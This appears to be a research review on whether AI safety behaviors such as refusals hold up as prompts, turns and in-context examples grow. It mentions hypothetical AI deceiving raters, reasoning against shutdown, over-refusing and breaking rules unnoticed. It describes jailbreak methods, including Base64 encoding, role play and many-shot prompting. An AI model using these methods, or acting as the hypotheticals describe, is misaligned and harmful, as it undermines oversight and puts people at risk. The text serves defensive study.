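# Do safety behaviors extrapolate along the same axes as capabilities?

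## What does it mean for a safety behavior to extrapolate?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it further to act as an assistant, and part of that training gives it safety behaviors, such as refusing harmful requests, being honest, declining to answer when unsure, or keeping to given limits. A safety behavior extrapolates if it persists when inputs, conversations, images or tasks grow past the range the safety training covered.

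A safety behavior may not extrapolate to longer prompts. A model can refuse a harmful request in a short prompt but comply when the same request comes with a very long text. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave xAI's Grok 4 Fast a set of harmful tasks, first alone and then followed by up to 200,000 tokens of random filler (a token is a word or a piece of one). Without filler, the model refused about 80 percent of the tasks. At 200,000 tokens, it refused about 10 percent according to the paper's abstract, or half as many as before according to its main text. But at that length Grok 4 Fast had also stopped completing harmless tasks, so it is unclear how much danger the drop in refusals poses. Interpreting such a result requires knowing what the model's training covered and how its competence changed over the same range.

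### Training stages and their lengths

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code, in sequences of a fixed length. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute pretrained them on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, in sequences of 8,192 tokens. Training on long sequences takes a lot of computing power, so most developers keep them short at this stage and lengthen them later.

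Developers lengthen a model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, in a separate training stage called context extension. Olmo 3's window grew from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens in this stage, which used 50 or 100 billion tokens of training, depending on the model's size, or at most two percent of the pretraining total. Only 34 percent of the mix was long text, because a trial with 66 percent hurt performance on short tasks more. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that other developers usually use 25 to 30 percent.

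Post-training then turns the result into an assistant, and most safety behaviors come from this stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example conversations. In preference training, it trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt and shifts toward the better one. In reinforcement learning, it generates responses, and a checking program or a judge model scores them.

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe much the same sequence for a Swiss family of models with a window of 262,144 tokens. Side by side, the longest sequences that the two teams allowed at each stage look like this:

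| Stage | Olmo 3 (tokens) | Apertus 1.5 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Context extension | 65,536 | 262,144 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 32,000 | 16,384, then a second round at 262,144 |
| Preference training | about 8,000 to 16,000 | 4,096, or 2,048 each for prompt and response |

These are maximum lengths, and the typical example is far shorter. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3's non-reasoning models has 2.15 million examples, and training the smaller of those models on it took 3.4 billion tokens. That is roughly 1,600 tokens per example, or 800 if the total counts both passes over the data. Since the team packs examples together, one 32,000-token sequence may hold twenty conversations or more. About 110,000 of the 2.15 million examples are safety prompts. Examples with many turns are also rare in Apertus 1.5's data, where only some 30,000 of 3.7 million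 text examples have three or more turns (a turn is one user message and the reply to it).

Reinforcement learning does not obviously fill the gap. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, retrained Olmo 3 on the model's published datasets and capped reinforcement-learning prompts at 2,048 tokens. The Apertus team's list of 349,300 reinforcement-learning prompts covers mathematics, code, instruction following, riddles and legal exam questions, but has no safety category.

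Xu and colleagues used full-length examples in the second round of Apertus fine-tuning because a test showed that the smaller model had become worse at long-range retrieval. After the first round, at 16,384 tokens, its score on RULER, a test of finding and counting things in long inputs, fell from 54.8 to 8.3 at the full window. Its scores on short inputs did not change. The long text examples train the model to count words, restore the order of shuffled sections and find planted facts. The round also included a small number of long tool-use examples. None of these examples teaches refusal. If refusal had also weakened at that length, the team would have needed a separate test to detect it.

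Behavior learned from short training sequences may still carry over to long contexts. The same team found that preference training and reinforcement learning both raised long-context scores, although neither stage used long documents, and took this as a sign that gains on short contexts carry over. Not every model loses as much as Apertus did. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that Ling-mini-2.0 could still retrieve planted facts across 128,000 tokens after supervised fine-tuning. *OctoLong* (2026) describes an open disagreement about whether short fine-tuning is sufficient after context extension. Earlier work found that it was, while more recent evidence favors dedicated training on long sequences. These findings all concern capabilities, and whether refusals carry over equally well is a separate empirical question.

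Training recipes also differ in the order of their stages. Ettinger and colleagues note that the developers of GLM 4.5, a Chinese open-weight model, extended its context only after supervised fine-tuning. *Instella* (2025) describes a model that followed instructions within a 4,000-token window before its developers extended the window to 128,000. Such a model learned its first assistant habits when its window was too short for a long prompt. Other teams deliberately train on long material. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) mixes longer sequences into the instruction data to preserve long-context ability, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) trains at 256,000 tokens on agent traces, which are records of a model's actions and the responses of its tools. In both cases, the stated purpose of the long data is again competence.

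None of this is public for most of the models people use. The most capable ones are available only through proprietary interfaces, as Xu and colleagues point out, and even the strongest openly released models typically come without their training data and recipes. An outsider can measure the length at which such a model stops refusing, but cannot tell whether it was trained on examples that long.

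### Axes, coverage and retention

An axis is a quantity that can grow past the range seen in training. The relevant ones are context length, the number of examples in a prompt, the number of turns, image resolution, and task horizon (the length of a task, measured in steps or in the time a skilled person would need).

Coverage is the range of an axis over which a behavior was trained. One model can have very different coverage for different behaviors. The larger Apertus 1.5 model was trained to count words in documents of up to 262,144 tokens, but the preference pairs that a judge had scored for honesty, among other things, were at most 4,096 tokens long. Honesty at 100,000 tokens would therefore require extrapolation from that stage of training, while counting words at the same length is within the trained range.

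Measuring along an axis is hard because longer tasks tend to be harder. If a test asks a model to trace paths through a network and lengthens the input by enlarging the network, a falling score could come from the added length or the added difficulty. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) dealt with this by keeping the question and its answer fixed and varying only the amount of irrelevant text around them. Across 18 models, performance still fell as the input grew. Axes also overlap. A conversation of fifty turns is also a long prompt, so a decline over turns may be due to length.

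Since competence slips too, a drop in safety does not by itself show that safety is the more fragile of the two. The comparison needs both. Let S be a safety score and C a capability score, with higher meaning better in each case. Let x0 be a short setting and x a long one. Retention is the score at x divided by the score at x0, and extrapolation is asymmetric when

S(x)/S(x0) < C(x)/C(x0)

for the same model on the same axis. Many studies report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. For this purpose it has to be turned round into the share that do not.

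In an invented example, a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly on short prompts and responds safely to 95 percent of harmful requests. On long prompts, the figures are 72 and 57 percent. Capability retention is 72/80, or 0.90, and safety retention is 57/95, or 0.60, so safety fell proportionally more than capability.

On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing earns 25 percent, so a model that started at 80 percent and has lost all its skill still shows a retention of 0.31. Unless the analyst subtracts the guessing score before calculating retention, capability will seem to hold up better than it does.

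The choice of scale can also reverse the verdict. Suppose capability again falls from 80 to 72 percent, as in the invented example, but safe responses fall from 99 to 90 percent. Retention is then 0.91 for safety and 0.90 for capability, so by the test above safety has held up marginally better. But safety has done far worse when measured by failures, because unsafe responses have risen tenfold, from 1 to 10 percent, while wrong answers have risen by a factor of 1.4, from 20 to 28 percent.

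Both counts are valid. Retention measures how much of a behavior is left, while failures measure how many harmful answers get through. Over a million harmful requests, the change above raises that number from 10,000 to 100,000. Odds are a reasonable compromise because they treat the two ends of the scale alike. The odds of a safe response drop from 99 to 1 down to 9 to 1, a factor of 11, and the odds of a correct answer drop from 4 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1, a factor of roughly 1.6. A finding of asymmetry is well supported when it appears on every scale, as in the first example, where unsafe responses rose more than eightfold. The evidence is weak when the finding depends on a ratio of tiny failure rates, since a 1 percent failure rate measured on 100 prompts is a single response.

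### Failure rate and exposure

On axes made of repeated steps, such as turns or task horizon, a long run can go wrong more often simply because it contains more chances to go wrong. Suppose a model has the same small probability p of a safety failure at every step, independently of what came before. It gets through one step safely with probability 1-p and through n steps with probability (1-p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

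1-(1-p)^n

If the probability p of a safety failure is 0.1 percent at each step, independent of the other steps, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5 percent over 100 steps and 63 percent over 1,000. The chance rises only because there are more steps, and the model is exactly as safe at step 1,000 as it was at step 1.

The 63 percent risk matters to anyone affected by a failure, and it is a good reason to want a very low p before letting a system run for long. But it is not evidence that a behavior failed to extrapolate. A failure to extrapolate would require p itself to rise with the step number, which can't be determined from totals alone. If p is 0.1 percent for the first 500 steps and 0.2 percent for the next 500, the chance of at least one failure is about 78 percent, the same as with a constant p of 0.15 percent. To tell the two apart, a study has to report the failure rate at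 different points in the run, counting only runs that had not already failed.

The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but real failures may cluster, with some tasks going wrong repeatedly and others never. The share of runs with at least one failure would then be lower than the formula predicts for the same average failure rate.

### Confounds

Even a well-built comparison can mislead if the safety score measures something other than safety. For example, a model can look safe because it is too confused to do harm. Past 50,000 tokens of filler, Grok 4 Fast's scores on harmful and harmless tasks both collapsed. In the same runs, safety fell sharply if S is the share of harmful tasks refused, but improved if S is the share left undone. Hadeliya and colleagues included matched harmless tasks, which expose this problem.

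Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, can look like caution. In the same study, GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, went from refusing about 5 percent of harmful tasks to refusing about 40 percent at 200,000 tokens, which gives it a safety retention of 8. But its score on harmless tasks halved, and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. A model that refuses more of everything has not become better at recognizing harm. Testing harmless requests at the same length would show whether the model refuses more of those too.

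The remaining confound is that a persistent adversary reads each reply and adjusts the next message, so the request at turn 20 may be much better crafted than the one at turn 1. The success rate then rises with the number of turns even if the model would respond to any given message exactly as it would have at the start. Researchers can separate improved attacks from weakened refusals by using a fixed script or by replaying the late messages in a fresh conversation. If the late messages work just as well there, the adversary has improved and the model's refusals have not weakened.

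## Why might safety extrapolate less far than capability?

Some researchers would expect a model to be capable but not safe on long inputs if developers train its capabilities on much longer inputs than its safety behaviors. Others expect safety to fail before competence even when developers train both on inputs of similar length. Still others think good values carry over to new situations more easily than capabilities do.

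### Inputs that safety training missed

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes a problem called mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied dataset than safety training, so a model learns many abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. When a request calls on one of those abilities, the model can carry it out but hasn't been taught to refuse. The paper also describes a separate cause of safety failures, competing objectives, in which an attacker words a request so that refusing would conflict with the model's training to follow instructions.

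The paper's clearest example of a mismatch is Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. Large models learn to read it during pretraining, but safety training examples probably don't include it. The researchers tried 32 harmful requests on several models. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 3 percent of them (one request) in plain English and 34 percent when both the request and the answer were in Base64. For Anthropic's Claude v1.3, the figure rose from 0 to 38 percent. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at 3 percent because it mostly couldn't read the encoding. The more capable GPT-4 was therefore less safe than GPT-3.5 Turbo on this kind of input, and Wei and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models gain abilities.

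Refusals may carry over better than the paper's headline numbers suggest. In the same paper, when only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 refused 88 percent of the time and Claude v1.3 refused 97 percent, so refusal mostly transferred to an encoding that safety training had probably never included. Refusal failed much more often when the answer also had to be in Base64. The paper's explanation is that the text a model has already written influences whether it goes on to refuse.

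Safety training that targets one kind of attack also seems to protect against that kind. There is evidence that Anthropic trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and role-play attacks almost always failed on it, including one that worked on 75 percent of the requests with GPT-4. But Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play setting, which suggests that it had partly learned to refuse role play in general. For each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one attack of another kind still succeeded.

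Wei and colleagues describe their confirmation of the hypothesis as indirect because they could not inspect the training data of GPT-4 or Claude. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called it a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for such failures were insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on the same idea, arguing that safety training uses limited data and tends to overfit to patterns in that data.

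Long prompts easily fit the definition of a mismatch, because a model can use them after context extension but its safety examples are mostly short. One attack in *Jailbroken*, a series of many unrelated requests, comes close to this case. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 44 percent of the requests, and Claude v1.3 to 47 percent. But *Jailbroken* did not vary the number of unrelated requests, so the result doesn't show whether length was responsible.

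It is disputed whether a lack of safety examples for a kind of input means that a model won't refuse harmful requests of that kind. Base64 changes every character of a request, but putting a harmful question after 100,000 tokens of English leaves its wording unchanged. If a model refuses because it recognizes what the request means, it could well still refuse despite the extra text.

Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't decode Base64, for instance, can't flag a harmful request written in it. By the same reasoning, a filter with a short context window can't properly protect a model with a long one.

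### Errors that the world corrects

In *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a much broader claim, that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Alignment here means the match between what a system pursues and what its developers want. Soares expects that some future system will master fields like physics and bioengineering without specific training for its most impressive feats. He calls this transition a "sharp left turn" and expects the system's alignment to fail at that point.

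Soares's main reason is that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Those lessons share a simple logical structure, much as arithmetic underlies every fact about counting apples. Soares compares this to a well that systems slide into once they begin to improve. But competence can serve almost any goal, and no similar well pulls a system toward the goals its developers prefer. Greater competence may even undo earlier safety training. For example, a system that learned to permit its own shutdown may later work out that shutdown would stop it from achieving almost any other goal.

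His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a related reason in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training then corrects the belief. Yudkowsky's phrase for this is "reality hits back". But training doesn't correct goals that lead to good behavior in every case the trainers check and bad behavior elsewhere, because the trainers don't see the bad behavior.

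*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), a post written at Goodfire AI, illustrates one possible reason with an example. Suppose flawed training data has taught a model that answers to logarithm problems almost always start with the digit 2. When the model relies on such an answer, its code fails or its simulated bridge behaves oddly, and it can track down the mistake. Now suppose flawed data has also taught the model to want to make people psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice this desire, but it can judge it only by the other desires it already has, and no failed test will reveal the problem.

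The post also argues that almost any training makes a model smarter, even if the training goes wrong. A developer who meant to train on weather records but used Spanish Wikipedia by accident would still end up with a more knowledgeable model. Teaching good values, however, takes precise supervision, and supervisors make mistakes, such as rewarding agreeableness over sincerity. This explanation differs from mismatched generalization. The post explicitly denies that overfitting to the training data is the main obstacle, and if that's right, adding more safety examples of the same sort won't be enough.

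*Will Capabilities Generalise More* (Ramana Kumar, 2022) collects nine arguments that safety extrapolates less far than capability and seven against. One argument against is that developers also train models on people's preferences, so bad behavior gets corrected just as false beliefs do. A commenter replied that such training corrects whatever lowers the raters' scores, and that deceiving the raters can raise those scores.

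Kumar also lists the counterargument that alignment only needs a pointer to something the model already understands, while capability needs a great deal of knowledge. GPT-3 cost millions of dollars to train but only thousands to fine-tune for summarizing. If safety training does create such a pointer, safety should extend as far as the model's understanding does, but there is no reason to expect this if it creates a collection of habits tied to the training examples. Much of the disagreement is about which of these a comparatively small amount of training produces.

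Soares expects present-day models to keep improving on measures of alignment and doesn't find this reassuring. He acknowledges that people who doubt him may therefore see little to change their minds until it is too late. For the same reason, experiments on current models can do little to confirm or refute his prediction.

### Judging and doing

Beren Millidge (2024) argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. He starts from a paper on training with human feedback, which conjectured that a reward model (a model that predicts how much people would like a response) usually generalizes better than the model it trains. Millidge thinks this reflects the fact that judging an outcome is, in general, easier than bringing it about. For example, checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want, even in new situations, well before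 they are good at getting it.

He also points out that developers often build a reward model as a small addition to a large language model. This works, which suggests that the language model has already learned most of what judging requires. People often discuss their values, so pretraining data contains a lot about them.

Millidge also argues that a judge who is unsure about an outcome can be cautious and assume it is bad, whereas anyone trying to achieve something has to handle uncertainty much more precisely. But a model that treats every unclear request as harmful will refuse more harmless requests as prompts become longer and harder to follow.

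A model's ability to judge what is harmful may extrapolate further than its tendency to act on that judgment. For example, it might recognize a harmful request in a long document and answer it anyway. Soares grants that models can learn to answer moral questions as well as any others, but he considers this weak evidence about what they will do. Millidge acknowledges that he doesn't fully understand how training instills values in a system, and that a model trained directly against a weaker reward model may find and exploit the reward model's flaws.

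An experiment could test separately whether a model recognizes harmful requests in long inputs and whether it refuses them. Researchers would give the model the same long prompt twice, once asking whether the request in it is harmful and once making the request. If the model still identifies the harm but no longer refuses, it has lost the refusal behavior while keeping the ability to recognize harm.

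### The analogy with evolution

Soares and Yudkowsky both argue from human evolution. Natural selection favored whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and it produced a very capable species. Even when humans became clever enough to understand this, they did not adopt spreading their genes as a goal, and they invented contraception. Yudkowsky considers this the only known case of an optimization process producing general intelligence, and the resulting minds did not share its target.

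Quintin Pope, an AI researcher on the optimistic side, objects that evolution differs too much from AI training to be evidence about it. In most species, animals pass on their genes but almost nothing they learn. Humans also pass on knowledge through culture. Pope supposes that a brain makes two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. He calculates that even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it still advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. That would explain humanity's sudden leap in ability. AI developers have no comparable loss of learning to eliminate, because they already put most of a model's computing budget into one large training run.

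Pope's other objection, about values, is that the contraception story wrongly describes humans as a system trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one. People learn throughout their lives, in whatever environment they grow up in. Ancient and modern humans are therefore more like two models from separate training runs, and the difference between them is weak evidence of how one trained model would behave on unfamiliar inputs.

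If Pope is right, Soares loses his best example. The argument about missing corrections isn't affected, though, because it doesn't depend on evolution. The Goodfire post uses evolution only to illustrate a point it has already made with logarithms.

Pope expects most alignment techniques to keep working, after some adjustment, when developers improve a model's capabilities. He suggests testing this by choosing one capability technique and one alignment technique, then measuring whether the first weakens the second. One such experiment would be to extend a model's context window and then retest its refusals.

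### Autonomy and supervision

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, tried in 2025 to work out when each side is right. He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, so he instead imagines a designer who gives humans a set of drives, such as a taste for sugar, checks that they behave sensibly in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, and leaves. When she returns today, she finds soft drinks, video games and contraception. The drives have not changed, but humans have created options she never considered.

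Byrnes argues that safety may extrapolate less far than capability because of a loop in which people produce ideas, keep the ones that hold up and build on those. Anyone who runs the loop for long enough will reach situations unlike any in their training. Capability can carry over to these situations because experiments and logic can expose a bad idea in any field. Values have no such check, so Byrnes finds the pessimists' argument stronger for a system that runs the loop alone.

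The optimists' case is much stronger when people stay involved at every step, because people can form an opinion about each new option as it comes up and pass it on to the system. They can also object to things they don't know how to do. Byrnes, for example, opposes creating a super-plague, although he wouldn't know how to make one.

So the outcome depends largely on how much a system does without people. Byrnes thought the public models of early 2025 did not run the full loop to any significant degree, partly because they kept what they worked out in use only as long as the context window lasted. He expected later systems to run the loop by themselves and was mostly pessimistic about the results. One reader replied that developers describe the values they want in far more detail than the designer in the story did, and that capabilities grow gradually enough for developers to fix problems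 in each generation of models.

Input length and task length are separate axes because they differ in autonomy. Pasting in a long document does not make a model more autonomous, but an agent that works for hours fills its context with its own plans and results, which possibly nobody has read.

### Longer inputs are not new domains

Soares, Millidge, Pope and Byrnes are mostly concerned with systems that enter new fields or become far more capable. A model that reads 200,000 tokens instead of 2,000 is still the same model, and the request may be the same too. Refusals that fail at that length therefore add little support to Soares's prediction about what happens after a leap in ability, and refusals that hold don't rule it out.

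The pessimists also assume that competence will carry over, which may not hold for long inputs. The smaller Apertus model, for example, lost long-range retrieval.

Mismatched generalization applies fairly directly to long inputs, because safety training may not have included inputs of that length. The argument about missing corrections applies best to long tasks. A coding agent that writes a faulty function will often see a test fail and fix the function. If it edits a file it was told to leave alone, it may get no error message. Over hundreds of steps, the agent could keep fixing its coding mistakes while its rule violations accumulate.

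### Three predictions

Suppose a model has a context window of 262,144 tokens. Its developers trained its capabilities on examples of up to 65,536 tokens but its refusals on examples of up to 4,096. They then extend the refusal training to 65,536 tokens.

If coverage is the cause, refusals should weaken somewhere past 4,096 tokens before the extra training, while competence holds up, and the extra training should close the gap. Beyond 65,536 tokens, training covers neither behavior, so both should decline at about the same rate. *Broadening the training set for alignment* recommends a more general version of this remedy, in which alignment training covers more kinds of decisions in a wider range of contexts.

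The cause may instead be that competence rests on general methods that work at any length, while refusal is a habit that only training reinforces. If so, the extra training may help up to 65,536 tokens, but at 131,072 refusals will again fall faster than competence. Another round of training would only change the length at which the gap opens.

Safety may also extrapolate as far as capability does. If refusing depends on the same ability to read a long prompt as other tasks do, safety and capability should decline together from the start, even though the refusal training stopped at 4,096 tokens.

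| Explanation | Before the extra training | Up to 65,536 tokens, after it | Beyond 65,536 tokens, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Safety declines first | The gap closes | Both decline together |
| Nature of safety behaviors | Safety declines first | The gap may close | Safety declines first again |
| No special asymmetry | Both decline together | There is no gap to close | Both decline together |

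A study that extends safety training and tests only within the new range can't distinguish the first two explanations. It must also test beyond that range, on a model whose safety and capability training are comparable in amount as well as maximum length. Context extension alone can take tens of billions of tokens, so a few thousand long refusal examples would still amount to far less training, and that difference could explain a gap beyond the new range.

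The explanation may also differ between axes. For example, the lack of outside correction could matter a great deal for an agent that works alone for hours, but hardly at all for a model answering a single question at the end of a long document.

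## Do refusals hold as examples in the prompt multiply?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. For instance, a model shown several English words with their French translations will usually translate the next word without any instruction. The same ability can undo a refusal. In many-shot prompting, someone fills a prompt with dozens or hundreds of examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, then adds a new harmful question at the end. Models that refuse this question when it is asked alone may answer it after enough examples.

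Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured how this effect grows with the number of examples. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it learned to refuse in safety training. This one had only just become practical, because the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023.

### From 5 examples to 256

The team formatted its examples as earlier exchanges between a user and the model, and ran three kinds of test. The first asked for help with misuse, such as weapons or disinformation. The second asked yes-or-no questions about traits like psychopathy, with examples that gave the malevolent answer. The third asked harmless questions, with examples that answered with insults.

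Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude 2.0. Five examples had no effect on the tasks tested, but 256 worked consistently. On the misuse requests, the share of harmful answers was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens. With 205 examples, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 61 percent of requests in the deception category. If the rate with five examples was zero, safety retention in that category was 0.39.

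The team also asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B the personality questions. About 128 examples were enough to make every model adopt the harmful behavior. Some team members then repeated the attack with separately written code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The attack succeeded against Claude 2.0 more often than any other in that benchmark.

More examples also make a longer prompt, and *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) found that the length matters more than the content of the examples. But length can't fully explain how Claude 2.0 behaved. The model still refused questions about deception when all the examples were about discrimination, but when the examples covered a range of topics other than deception, it answered those questions about as often as if the examples had been about deception. The varied examples apparently taught it to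 comply in general.

### The power law

While a model still refuses every time, a count of harmful answers can't show how close it is to failing. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured how much probability the model gave to specific harmful answers. That probability rose steadily with the number of examples, according to a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C n^(−a) + K

P is the probability that the model writes a particular harmful answer after n examples, and E is an average over many questions and answers. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so the minus sign makes the left side positive. A lower value means harmful answers are more likely.

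C sets the height of the curve and is unrelated to the capability score C in the definition of retention. When K is zero, C is the value after one example. The exponent a sets how fast the curve falls. Each doubling of n multiplies C n^(−a) by 2^(−a), which is about 0.71 if a is 0.5. K is a floor that the curve approaches as n grows but never reaches.

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the law is a straight line if K is zero and levels off if K is above zero. For all five models, the measured curves became straight once there were enough examples.

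The law describes the probability of an answer's exact wording. A harmful answer can be worded in many ways, so any one wording may stay very improbable even when the model is almost certain to write something harmful. The curve can show how quickly a model is approaching failure, but researchers have to sample actual responses to find the level at which harmful answers become common.

### The ability behind the attack

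Anil and colleagues found the same kind of law when they gave models more and more examples of ordinary tasks, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions. This makes the number of examples different from the other axes. A refusal may weaken in a long document because the model has lost track of something. With more examples, the model gets better at learning from its prompt, and that improvement defeats the refusal. Capability retention, measured on in-context learning, rises above 1 while safety retention falls.

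Removing the weakness while keeping the ability is hard because users want examples to override a model's habits. A lawyer who supplies 200 contracts labelled under her firm's own scheme wants the model to follow that scheme, even where the model's training suggests other labels. Refusing is also a habit learned in training. If developers made a model less responsive to examples in general, they would weaken the attack but also make the model less useful to the lawyer. A selective fix has to make the model's response depend on what the examples teach.

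Anil and colleagues say that protection may be difficult if the same internal circuits support both many-shot attacks and ordinary in-context learning. The matching curves are only modest evidence of shared circuits, since different mechanisms can produce power laws. The team found two such mechanisms in simplified models of induction heads, which are parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict whatever followed it. They did not establish whether real models use either mechanism.

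Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. They recorded the internal activity of two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as each processed the same harmful question after 1 to 16 harmful examples. With one example, the activity resembled the models' response to harmful requests. It shifted with each increase in the number of examples, and at 16 it resembled their response to harmless requests. The examples may therefore weaken a model's recognition of harm as well as its tendency to refuse.

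Chen and colleagues interpret the shift as temporary fine-tuning that happens while the model reads the prompt. The measurements support this better than the derivation does. Their formula averages the effects of the examples, so a hundred similar examples would move the model no further than one, unless the step size also grew.

Larger models tend to learn faster from examples, which may make them easier to attack. Anil and colleagues found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have larger exponents and to need fewer harmful examples. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence for this trend preliminary but particularly concerning. The comparison covers only one model family, so it doesn't show whether better safety training could offset the effect of size.

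### What fine-tuning changed

Anil and colleagues tracked the power law during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both raised C, which made harmful answers less likely when the prompt held few examples, but neither reduced the exponent a.

The law shows how much protection this gives. Suppose harmful answers become common when the left side of the law falls to some threshold t. With K = 0, that happens when C n^(−a) = t. Solving for n gives the number of examples an attacker needs:

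n* = (C/t)^(1/a)

If a is 0.5, then 1/a is 2, and doubling C multiplies the number of examples by four. An attacker who needed 256 examples would need 1,024. At 250 tokens each, those would take up 256,000 tokens, which would still fit in Apertus 1.5's window of 262,144. Raising C further increases the number of examples needed, but some finite number is always enough.

Changing the exponent has a much larger effect. The table uses invented values, with t set to 1:

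| Case | C | a | K | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| C doubled | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 400 |
| a halved | 10 | 0.25 | 0 | 10,000 |
| a cut to a fifth | 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 billion |
| Floor raised to the threshold | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | No number is enough |

If a fell to zero, extra examples would make no difference, and a model that started above the threshold would stay there. A floor K at or above the threshold would also stop the attack, however many examples the prompt contained. Anil and colleagues therefore recommend that defenses reduce a or raise K.

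The benefit of raising C depends on the exponent a. Doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed by 1,024 if a is 0.1, but only by two if a is 1. If larger models do have larger exponents, the same increase in C protects them less. Attackers can also lower C by combining many-shot prompting with certain other jailbreaks. If a is 0.5, halving C cuts the number of examples they need to a quarter.

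A high C may still be enough to protect a model with a limited context window, as Anil and colleagues acknowledge. If n* examples don't fit in the window, the attack fails in practice. But if a developer later extends the window, n* examples could fit even if nothing else about the model changes.

The team also wrote harmless responses to prompts with up to ten harmful examples, fine-tuned a model on them, and tested it on prompts with up to 30. C rose but a hardly changed, although the tests included lengths covered in training. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts, with a smaller version of Claude 2.0, had the same result. After enough of the supervised training, harmful examples still made harmful responses more likely, but examples of good behavior no longer made good behavior more likely, because the model had already learned to produce it without them.

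The team also saw no significant change in K. But the lack of a ceiling follows from setting K to zero in the formula, and tests with at most 30 examples could easily miss a small floor.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) offers an explanation for this limited effect of post-training. In this account, a model assigns an initial probability to each task it might be facing and updates it with every example. Safety training lowers the initial probability of a harmful task, but the examples can raise it again. If training set the odds of compliance at 1 to 1,000 and each example doubled them, ten examples would bring the odds to roughly even. If further training made the initial odds a thousand times lower, an attacker would need only ten more examples.

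In controlled experiments, Arora and colleagues suppressed a behavior with fine-tuning or preference training, then tried to restore it with examples in the prompt. Their law accurately predicted when the behavior would return. Anil and colleagues cite a theoretical result that goes further: if a model infers from its context what kind of text it is continuing, then for any behavior the model is capable of, some long enough prompt will elicit it.

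On this account, a lasting defense would reduce the effect of each harmful example. A model might learn, for instance, that a conversation pasted into a user's message is not evidence of how the model itself behaves.

### Training that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, tried to teach a model something close to this. Panickssery also co-wrote the 2024 study. Chat models rely on special markers to tell the user's text from the assistant's. A company that hosts a model can strip these markers from whatever users type, so an attacker can only imitate them. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on prompts with 8 to 65 examples of harmful or insulting replies, half of them with imitated markers. Every prompt ended in a refusal or a polite answer. The training set had about 4,000 items, including ordinary conversations and number-sequence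 puzzles meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

With 48 examples of insults in the prompt, two judge models rated only 3 to 4 percent of the original model's replies as appropriate, compared with 97 to 100 percent of the fine-tuned model's. On held-out questions from the harmful dataset used in training, fine-tuning raised the share of appropriate replies from about 55 to 98 percent. It also changed the slope of the insult curve from −0.013 to 0.001, so extra examples practically stopped helping the attack.

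The fine-tuned model could still learn from examples in the prompt. It did as well as the original on a task whose rule could be learned only from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests. The main drawback was style, as judges preferred the original model's replies in long, harmless conversations by more than two to one. So training can make a model resist harmful examples and still learn from useful ones, at least in a small model and with a few dozen examples.

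Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the 2024 result to the imitated markers, because training without them didn't generalize beyond its own examples. The two studies also differed in their models and in how far they tested beyond the training range. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery tested almost entirely within the range they had trained on, so their success doesn't show that the refusals extrapolate.

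On the harmful dataset used in training, the curve still sloped slightly downward. Projecting it forward, they estimate that harmful answers would return at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, about four times the longest prompt they could test. They say training on longer attacks might fix any such failure.

### Defenses in the prompt

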